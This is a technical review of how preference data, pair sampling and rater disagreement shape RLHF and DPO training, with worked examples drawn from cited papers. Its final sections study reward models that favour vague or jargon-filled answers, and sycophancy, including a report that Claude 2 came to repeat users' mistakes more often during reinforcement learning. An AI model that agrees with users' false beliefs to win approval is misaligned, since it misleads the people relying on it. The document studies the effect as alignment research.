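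Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. This is plausible for recognizing a crisis prompt. But a Bradley-Terry reward model of any size gives each response a single score, which cannot represent some preferences.

### Why one score per response may not be enough

Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply along a chain. If raters prefer A to B with odds of 2 to 1 and B to C with odds of 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C with odds of 6 to 1. The company can check this by having many raters judge all three pairs among three responses. If the odds do not multiply, no set of scores can make every penalty in the loss zero, and the weights on those penalties affect which scores the model learns.

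Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, work out what a reward model learns in that case. Suppose both responses in each pair come from a distribution $\pi$, and let $r^\pi$ be the best-fitting scores. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of $y$ to zero gives, with the prompt omitted,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[\sigma(r^\pi(y)-r^\pi(z))\big].$$

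So the model reproduces each response's average win rate against the sampled opponents, though it may be wrong about individual pairs. Munos and colleagues prove that if it is wrong about any pair, some other distribution over the same responses leads to different scores. Their proof takes a pair $(y,y')$ that the model gets wrong, makes $y'$ a more common opponent, and halves the share of every other response. The old scores then give the wrong average win rate for $y$, so they no longer fit best. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the scores change much or that the ranking changes.

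### How pooled raters are ranked

Pooling raters who disagree is a common way to violate Bradley-Terry. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Its hypothetical example is a college admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most of these customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which seriously harms the students who need it.

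Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule based on a candidate's average win rate against the others. Their theorem assumes that all pairs are equally likely. Halpern and colleagues give the general form, in which each opponent counts in proportion to how often the sampling draws it:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\sum_z \pi(z)\,P(y\succ z).$$

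This is the left side of the earlier equation. The right side increases with the score of $y$, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst and 40% rank them B, C, A. Raters then prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C always. If the company samples the three responses equally and a response drawn against itself counts as a tie, the Borda counts are

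- B: (0.4 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.633
- A: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.567

Now suppose A and B each make up 45% of the sampled responses and C only 10%. The counts become

- A: 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.555
- B: 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.505

A now ranks first, although no rater has changed their mind. Solving for the best-fitting scores shows how the reward model misjudges individual pairs under both designs:

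| Comparison | Share of raters | Fitted, equal shares | Fitted, 45/45/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% | 55% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% | 82% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% | 78% |

Comparisons with C help B because B always beats C, while A loses to C 40% of the time. A's lead over B equals 0.1 minus half of C's share of the sample, so B ranks first whenever that share is above 20%. The company could exceed 20% by adding answers from a weak model to make labeling easier, or by including many near-duplicates of C.

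Policy training can amplify the difference. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and the KL penalty is $\beta=0.1$, the RLHF formula makes B 21 times as likely as A under equal sampling. Under the other design, it makes A 8 times as likely as B. The policy that DPO learns also depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

The mix of raters also affects the result. With equal sampling, A overtakes B once the first group makes up more than two thirds of the raters instead of 60%. Importance weights for prompts cannot correct either effect, because both arise within a single prompt.

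To detect such disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that estimate a distribution of scores for each response rather than a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no label showing which standard applied. The method identified the hidden context and showed greater uncertainty where the two standards conflicted. A company could use this to find prompts where it should re-examine its choice of opponents or raters.

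### How large the loss can be

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage by how much users value the responses they receive. Each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and follows their own Bradley-Terry model, preferring $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(y')))$. A larger $\eta$ means more consistent choices. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half the best achievable average utility.

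If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

because comparisons do not fully reveal how strongly people feel. For users who would choose their least favorite response over their favorite 1% of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.6 and this limit is 2.34. RLHF's bounds depend on how the company draws its pairs:

| Setting | Worst-case distortion of RLHF |
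|---|---|
| No limit on moving away from the reference policy, responses drawn independently | Between about $\eta$ and the square of the limit above |
| Policy must stay close to the reference, responses drawn in very different proportions from it | At least exponential in $\eta$ |
| The two responses in a pair drawn jointly | Unbounded |

In the first setting, RLHF's distortion is at most 5.5 when $\eta=4.6$. The exponential bound comes from an example with three responses, a, b and c, where c appears in the dataset far more often than the others. Most users love c, like a slightly and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority loves b. Nearly all the comparisons involving a or b are against c, and the minority's support gives b a slightly better win rate than a in those comparisons. The reward model therefore scores b above a. This would do little harm if the policy could produce c, but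 the reference policy almost never does, and the KL limit prevents a large increase. The policy is effectively limited to a and b, and training moves it toward b, although a has far higher average utility.

To reduce this mismatch, a company can draw its responses from the policy it is about to train, though Gölz and colleagues leave open how much this improves the guarantee. The LLM-jp-4 developers paired the best answers with the worst, which falls outside the first setting because the two responses are drawn jointly. These bounds concern worst cases constructed for a single prompt, so they do not show that an ordinary dataset loses nearly this much.

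### Learning pairwise preferences instead of scores

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model that receives both responses and predicts which one a rater would prefer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its best prediction for each pair is the share of raters who prefer the first response, however often the pair occurs. In the example it learns 60%, 60% and 100% under either design. Training then looks for the policy

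$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

which no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the raters' preference. In the example it always answers A, which 60% of raters prefer to each alternative.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, in the limit of unlimited data, Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion regardless of how the company samples its pairs. This is an advantage over RLHF, but it doesn't settle whether A should win. Forty percent of raters rank A last, while everyone ranks B first or second. Which one wins also depends on who the raters are, since B wins if the first group falls below half of them.

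A simpler option is to collect several ratings per pair and train an ordinary reward model on the majority's choice, which Halpern and colleagues note many developers already do. In the example, this model ranks A first whatever the sampling shares are. But majorities can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and then the sampling determines the winner again. Nash learning handles a cycle by spreading probability over several responses.

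With limited data, even the preference model depends on the sampling design, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge, because it is less accurate where there are few comparisons. When each user gives one comparison, the main error term in Gölz and colleagues' finite-sample bound for Nash learning is proportional to $1/(\mu_{\min}\sqrt{n})$, ignoring logarithms, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the sampling share of the rarest response and $n$ is the number of comparisons. If that share falls from one third to 10%, the same guarantee needs about 11 times as many comparisons.

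Choosing pairs during training can help. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) analyzes a related method for $m$ possible responses. The number of comparisons in its guarantee grows with $m(m-1)/2$ if pairs are random, but only with $m-1$ if one response in each pair comes from the current policy. For 100 responses, these factors are 4,950 and 99. The method also gives the policy information about which groups a user belongs to, so the policy sees part of the hidden context. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

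Evidence from language models is more limited. Munos and colleagues trained summarization models and used a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. One version of Nash learning beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons, but another won only 14.8%. Munos and colleagues caution that Nash learning and RLHF relied on different learned models, so the comparison does not establish which is better. They also did not vary how the training pairs were sampled, so the experiment does not test the claimed robustness to sampling.

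## How the frequency of response pairs steers DPO

A flexible enough reward model can learn Bradley-Terry scores from almost any mix of pairs. DPO represents these scores only through the policy's response probabilities, so the policy must also be able to express them. When it can't, the most frequent pairs determine which preferences the policy gets right, even with unlimited labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

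### DPO as a weighted projection

By the closed form behind DPO, a policy implies the score $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for each response. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot set all these scores independently. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of scores it can express. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that with unlimited labels DPO learns

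$$r_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\sum_{x,y,y'}n_{x,y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares $y$ with $y'$. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto $\mathcal{R}$, and the counts define which point of $\mathcal{R}$ is closest. As with a reward model, the counts have no effect if $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward. Otherwise DPO is misspecified, and it trades errors on rare pairs for accuracy on common ones.

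### An example with three responses

Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $(e^{\theta}, e^{-\theta}, 1)$. The policy starts at $\theta=0$, where all three responses are equally likely. Raising $\theta$ favors response 1, and lowering it favors response 2, which has the highest reward.

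Write $t=\beta\theta$. The implied scores are $t$, $-t$ and 0, plus a constant that they share. The policy therefore predicts that response 1 beats response 2 with probability $\sigma(2t)$ and beats response 3 with probability $\sigma(t)$, while response 2 beats response 3 with probability $\sigma(-t)$. The true probabilities are $\sigma(-1)=0.269$, $\sigma(1)=0.731$ and $\sigma(2)=0.881$. Differentiating the loss gives

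$$\frac{dL}{dt}=2n_{12}\big[\sigma(2t)-0.269\big]+n_{13}\big[\sigma(t)-0.731\big]+n_{23}\big[0.881-\sigma(-t)\big].$$

At the start, $t=0$ and every $\sigma$ is one half, so the slope is $0.462\,n_{12}-0.231\,n_{13}+0.381\,n_{23}$. Training moves against the slope. It raises $\theta$, which is the wrong way, whenever

$$0.231\,n_{13}>0.462\,n_{12}+0.381\,n_{23}.$$

The loss is convex in $t$, so its minimum lies on the same side as the first step.

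Suppose the dataset compares responses 1 and 3 in 900 pairs and has 50 of each other kind. The left side is 208 and the right side 42, so training goes the wrong way. With equal counts it goes the right way. Solving for the minimum with $\beta=1$ gives the following policies:

| Training | $\theta$ | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
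| DPO, counts of 900, 50 and 50 | 0.60 | 54% | 16% | 30% | 1.87 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true scores | −1.00 | 9% | 67% | 24% | 2.42 |

Training on the skewed dataset makes the policy worse than it was before training. The 900 pairs correctly show that response 1 is better than response 3, but this policy can make response 1 more likely relative to response 3 only by making response 2 less likely. A reward model with a separate score for each response would learn the right scores from the same 1,000 pairs, apart from sampling error, and RLHF would then make response 2 more likely.

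If the other two kinds of pair are equally common, the reversal begins when comparisons of responses 1 and 3 exceed about 65% of the data. Drawing both responses at random from the starting policy would produce equal counts of all three kinds of pair and avoid the reversal. Broad coverage alone does not prevent it, since every response here appears in the data and has a one in three chance under the starting policy.

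### AuxDPO

To remove the dependence on counts, Gopalan and colleagues add an adjustable offset $\delta$ to each response's score:

$$L(\theta,\delta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})+\delta_{w,i}-\delta_{l,i}\big)+\lambda\,\|\text{average of }\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2.$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the score that the policy implies. Without the penalty in the last term, the offsets could account for all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing. The penalty limits the offsets to reward differences that would not change the policy RLHF reaches, at least for a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to its starting point.

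In the example, the offsets settle at 1.5 for responses 1 and 2 and 0 for response 3. They account for the lead that the first two responses share over the third, which the policy cannot represent. With $\theta=-0.5$, the total scores are 1, 2 and 0, which reproduce all three true differences exactly, so the counts no longer matter. Gopalan and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where AuxDPO reached $-0.50$ with both skewed and equal counts. The exact RLHF solution for $\beta=1$ is about $-1.0$, so AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only half as far. The two solutions agree when $\beta$ is large.

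On language models, AuxDPO outperformed DPO in all the main tests, and often in further tests that varied the number of trainable parameters. For example, Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of the multiple-choice questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark correctly before training. After training on UltraFeedback, a public set of general prompts with AI-rated responses, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The advantage was also large when only a few parameters were trainable, which fits the misspecification account. However, only the simulations varied the pair counts, so the language-model results do not show how much of the gain comes from removing the sensitivity to frequency. AuxDPO reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the GPUs.

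### How chosen and rejected responses determine the policy

Pair counts are one part of the design. Another is which responses end up as chosen and which as rejected. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that if a dataset draws the two independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

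$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

This is the policy counterpart of Pukdee and colleagues' result that a reward model learns the log ratio of two generators' probabilities. It holds even if the Bradley-Terry model does not describe the raters. The exponent makes the policy very sensitive to the ratio. With $\beta=0.1$, a response twice as common among chosen responses as among rejected responses gains a factor of $2^{10}=1{,}024$ over a response equally common in both. If $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, DPO reproduces the distribution of chosen responses.

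Many ordinary datasets violate the independence assumption. In the three-response example, suppose the company draws pairs at random and raters label them. Response 2 wins 70.4% of its comparisons, counting a comparison with itself as half a win, and response 1 wins 50%. The formula then gives a score difference of 0.87 between them, but the true difference is 1. Best-against-worst pairs from one set of samples also violate the assumption.

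Pan and colleagues infer from the theorem that chosen responses matter more than rejected ones. The trained policy is unlikely to become much better than the chosen responses, and changing the rejected ones has little effect where chosen responses are rare. To test this, they used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings. They measured quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 judge compares answers to 805 questions with those of a GPT-4 model. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length. Before this training, the model scored 12.7%.

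| Quality of the response that varies | Chosen is always the best, rejected varies | Rejected is always the worst, chosen varies |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5% | – |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Best | – | 36.5% |

Changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen response moved it by 10.7. In a second test, widening the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses from 1.9 to 3.5 points, with the chosen responses unchanged, raised the win rate by only 1.4 points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly the same raised it by 7 to 9 points. Imitating the best responses, without using any rejected ones, gave a win rate of 35.8%, close to the 37.6% from a version of DPO that took its rejected responses from the current policy.

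The responses came from several models, so a higher quality tier may also contain more text from stronger models. The benefits also varied by skill. With prompts from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, every pairing raised the AlpacaEval score but lowered accuracy on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyze a single training step. If responses do not influence one another, DPO raises a response's probability when its true win rate against the opponents in the data exceeds the rate the policy predicts. The change is larger for responses that occur more often, and the probability of a response that never occurs stays the same. Real responses share words and ideas, so changing the probability of one also changes the probabilities of others, and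 many chosen responses can become less likely. Kim and colleagues also replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the best of several samples from the model. The resulting policy beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. A second round, which started from that policy and used its samples, raised the figure to 58.6%, though it also involved more training.

### Best against worst, or a random pair

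A developer who samples many answers to a prompt must decide which two to pair. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that DPO converges faster if training favors pairs in which one answer has a much higher reward and a much higher probability under the current policy. This supports pairing the best answer with the worst, but fast convergence does not guarantee a good chatbot.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 and paired the best sample with the worst. Win rates fluctuated or fell for three of four models, and for the fourth they rose slightly before falling. With 200 samples, these pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six sets compared but not the best policy, which suggests overfitting.

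The same team then tried 21 pairings, defined by the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. The best results usually came from pairing a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected response two standard deviations below it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on these pairs had a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than with the usual method. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate fell to 34.6%.

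This drop of nearly 14 points seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that rejected responses matter little. The results may differ because the paired responses were more similar in one study than in the other. Xiao and colleagues took both responses from the same model, so two answers with similar rewards could be hard to tell apart. Pan and colleagues drew on several models, and even their "best" and "high" responses may have differed clearly. Their theorem also implies that DPO learns nothing when the chosen and rejected distributions are identical. Both results are consistent with the idea that the rejected response has to be recognizably worse than the chosen one, but that making it even worse brings little or no benefit.

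Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, compared best-against-worst pairs with random ones directly. They sampled six answers per prompt from the model they were about to train. One dataset paired the best answer with the worst, and the other paired two random answers and chose the one with the higher reward. The prompts came from UltraFeedback or from Magpie-Air, a set of synthetic prompts. After DPO, the average rewards on new prompts were as follows:

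| Model and prompts | Before DPO | Best against worst | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 0.152 | 0.176 | 0.180 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 0.160 | 0.182 | 0.181 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.129 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.135 | 0.148 | 0.146 |

Neither method is consistently better. Random pairs had a clear lead only for Llama on Magpie-Air, and best-against-worst pairs had a smaller lead for Mistral on UltraFeedback. Matrenok and colleagues trained each configuration once, so their error bars don't include the variation between training runs.

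An excessive reward gap probably does not explain why random pairs won in the first row. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of six answers are on average 2.5 standard deviations apart, less than the gap of 4 that worked well for Xiao and colleagues. The best and worst of 200 are 5.5 apart, so the problem they found with extreme pairs arises mainly for developers who sample many answers. Their remedy is to pair the best of all the samples, as the chosen answer, with the worst of five random ones, as the rejected answer.

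The benefit of selecting good answers may also shrink during training. Kim and colleagues analyze a simple linear model in which pairing the best of several samples with a random one gives more information per pair than pairing two random samples when the policy is far from its target, but less when the policy is close to it.

The rule for ranking answers also matters. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026), two rules each selected 4,000 pairs from the same candidates, and the policies trained on them scored 0.758 and 0.596 on Answer@16, a measure based on 16 draws. A third rule shared only 15% of its pairs with the better of the two, yet its policy scored 0.770, so similar results do not require the same pairs. More elaborate selection is not always worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random with active selection in online DPO, where the policy generates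 new responses as it trains, and finds that random selection is hard to beat.

### The model's own responses or a stronger model's

The evidence that chosen responses should be good suggests taking them from the strongest model available, but that model may phrase its answers in ways the trained model would rarely produce. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared sampling five responses per prompt from the trained model with sampling them from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, pairing the best response with the worst in each case. In the paper's mixed method, the larger model writes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) and the trained model completes the answer.

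| Trained model | Own responses | Stronger model's | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.1% | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.4% | 65.8% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.4% | 50.7% | 56.1% |

These are length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates. In the first two rows, the stronger model's responses had higher rewards than the trained model's own but led to slightly worse policies. With Athene-70B as the outside model, Gemma-2-9B's win rate fell to 57.2%. For Gemma-2-9B, the mixed responses kept most of the gain in reward and were almost as typical of the trained model as its own responses. For Llama, they kept less than a third of the gain and were somewhat less typical than the model's own responses, though still far more typical than the stronger model's. Part of the mixed responses' advantage may come from tuning, since Wang and colleagues searched for good training settings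 for the mixed method but used recommended settings for the model's own responses.

The stronger model's responses did work clearly better for a version of Mistral 7B that had been trained to do little more than imitate example answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar text does less harm to such a model. Pan and colleagues also started from a model trained only by imitation, which may be why higher-quality chosen responses helped so much, whatever their source.

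The outside responses also have to be better than what the model already writes. Matrenok and colleagues' Llama model, which had also learned only by imitation, reached a reward of 0.190 when trained on the responses supplied in Magpie-Air, which a stronger model had written, and at most 0.180 when trained on its own. On UltraFeedback, whose supplied responses were of lower quality, it reached 0.145 with those responses and 0.149 with its own. Mixing outside responses with the model's own can also help. When Pan and colleagues took 10% of their data from the current policy, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% if the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% if they were poor.

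So the company would first need to check whether an outside model's answers are better than its own chatbot's. If the chatbot has already had extensive preference training, its own answers are the safer default, with a moderate number of stronger answers added.

### New prompts and responses since 2024

In 2024, researchers found that the scores implied by a DPO policy ranked responses less accurately than those from an explicit reward model when the prompts or responses differed from the training data, even though both fit the training data about equally well. At the time, this was a reason to prefer RLHF when deployment would differ from the training data.

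Later work offers partial explanations. Kim and colleagues show that the DPO loss does not constrain responses outside the data. A policy can achieve a perfect loss by getting the relative probabilities of the compared responses right, even if it assigns arbitrary probabilities to all other responses. RLHF generates new responses during training and scores them, but those scores can also be wrong. Gopalan and colleagues add that pairs can conflict when a policy is too limited to satisfy them all at once.

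Their results show that the problem persisted in ordinary DPO in 2025. After DPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B did worse on several MMLU-Pro subjects. Its accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6% in history and from 27.3% to 23.6% in law. AuxDPO raised accuracy to 47.4% in history and 34.5% in law. These experiments compare AuxDPO with other direct methods but not with an explicit reward model, so they do not show whether it closes the gap found in 2024.

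Developers have also changed how they use DPO. Matrenok and colleagues point to Llama 3, whose developers ran DPO in several rounds and sampled new responses from the latest model each time. This reduces the mismatch in responses, because each round compares the current model's own responses. It doesn't change the mismatch in prompts. If the company reuses its balanced set of prompts in every round, a quarter of the new pairs will still concern personal crises.

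## Evidence that dataset composition shows up in trained models

If a quarter of the company's training prompts concern personal crises, the theory predicts that its chatbot may behave differently from one trained on ordinary traffic. Some researchers have looked for such effects in language models by tracing response features, such as lists and flattery, from the preference labels into reward models and chatbots. Others have changed the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in safety training and measured how often the resulting model refuses harmless requests.

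### Lists, jargon and vagueness in reward models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined four reward models trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset. They looked at five features of responses: length, structure (the use of lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user). In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used a list, the labels favored it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the labels favored it 54.4% of the time.

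These rates mix the effect of a feature with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. For example, a response with a list may also be more thorough. To isolate each feature, the team had a language model rewrite an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. Both responses in the resulting counterfactual pair are rewrites, so the side effects of rewriting should roughly cancel. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

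The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs. This figure counts every pair in which the list gets the higher score, however small the difference. It therefore measures something different from the 65.5% figure, and the rise from one to the other does not by itself show that the models exaggerated the preference. If nothing else differed between the versions, a reward model that had learned a preference of exactly 65.5% would score the list higher in 100% of pairs.

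When compared with people on the same pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs for lists, but in more than half for vagueness and jargon, which is worse than chance. Across the five features, the average correlation between a response having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. On average, people slightly disliked responses with more of these features, while the model scored them higher. Lists are an exception, since people liked them too.

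### What raters prefer and which pairs they saw

A feature can win often in a dataset because raters like it or because of the pairs they happened to see. Suppose a stronger model uses lists in 60% of its answers and a weaker model in 20%. Raters prefer the stronger model's answer 72% of the time, whatever its format. If the company pairs the two models' answers, only the stronger model uses a list in 48% of pairs, and only the weaker one does in 8%. Among the pairs that differ in format, lists win

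$$\frac{0.48\times0.72+0.08\times0.28}{0.48+0.08}=65.7\%$$

of the time. This is almost the same rate as in Skywork, although no rater in the example cares about lists. A reward model that could judge quality directly would have no reason to reward lists, but a weaker one would use them as a clue to quality.

Counterfactual pairs, which differ in little besides one feature, help distinguish the two explanations. In these pairs, people chose the list about as often as the reward models did, so the preference for lists is probably real. The preference for jargon looks more like a side effect of the training pairs. Their labels slightly favored jargon and the reward models rewarded it, but people liked it less when they judged counterfactual pairs. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that people may react differently to a feature when it stands out as the main difference.

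The team then changed the training data. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature and rewrote the rejected response to add it. The preferred response stayed the same, so in every new pair the response with the feature is the rejected one. A fairly small number of such pairs can remove an imbalance. If the response with a list is preferred in 655 of 1,000 pairs where only one response has a list, adding 310 pairs in which it is rejected lowers its win rate to 50%.

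After further training on these pairs, mixed with some ordinary ones, the reward models disagreed with people in 32.5% of cases on average, compared with 39.4% before. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The results varied by feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
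| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

The last two, lists and sycophancy, got worse because the reward models had not been overvaluing them. The models already chose lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so penalizing these features moved the models further from human preferences. A company using this method should first measure what people prefer on counterfactual pairs, then add new pairs only for features that its reward model overvalues.

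### How a small preference becomes a habit

A reward model's preference for a feature affects users once a policy trains against it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when this makes a feature more common. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it does not. The best policy under the RLHF objective weights each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so the share of responses with the feature changes by

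$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g(y),\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, as before, but Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for its inverse. The denominator is always positive, so the feature becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive. This happens when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among responses with the feature than among those without it. If $\beta$ is large, the condition simplifies to responses with the feature having a higher average score.

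The simplest case is a feature that adds a fixed amount to the score and is unrelated to everything else. A 65.5% preference corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.655/0.345)=0.64$. The policy then multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{0.64/\beta}$. If half the responses had the feature before training, the new shares are as follows:

| Raters' preference for the feature | Score gap | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.1 |
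|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65.5% | 0.64 | 65.5% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 56% | 0.24 | 56% | 62% | 92% |
| 54.4% | 0.18 | 54.4% | 59% | 85% |

At $\beta=1$ the optimal policy reproduces the raters' preference, and at lower values it exaggerates that preference. Even the 54.4% preference for jargon becomes a strong tendency to use it at $\beta=0.1$. Real training only approximates the optimal policy, and many prompts don't suit a list, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

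With a small $\beta$, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose a user states a false belief, and half the policy's responses agree with it. The responses that correct the user all score 1. Of the responses that agree, 90% score 0, and the other 10%, which are especially persuasive, score 3. The agreeing responses have a lower average score, 0.3, and at $\beta=2$ their share falls from 50% to 45%. But at $\beta=0.5$, their share rises to 85%. A company that compares only average scores would miss this increase.

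### Sycophancy

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that preference data reward agreement with the user. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic, on 23 features, then fitted a model that predicted raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, though truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to the middle row of the table above.

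Optimizing against a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 responses and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the chosen responses were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model came to repeat users' mistakes more often and give more feedback biased toward what the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so preference training cannot be its only source.

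Shapira and colleagues' condition can explain such mixed results, because the covariance can be positive on some prompts and negative on others. The researchers tested this on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then drew several responses from a chatbot and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more responses, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and decreased on the others. The overall effect of training therefore depends partly on how many prompts of each kind the company includes.

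The same analysis applies to the reward for agreeing with the user. Only mixed pairs, which compare a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user, give direct evidence of how raters weigh agreement against correction. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, the average score gap between the two responses equals the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins. In this ideal case, as before, the number of mixed pairs affects only how precisely the gap is estimated, so the bias that more data would not remove comes from the raters.

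A response can win most of its comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose the agreeing response wins 60% of the time against nine out of ten correcting responses, but only 1% of the time against the tenth. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model gives it a slightly lower average score than the correcting responses. A dataset audit that reports only win rates could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

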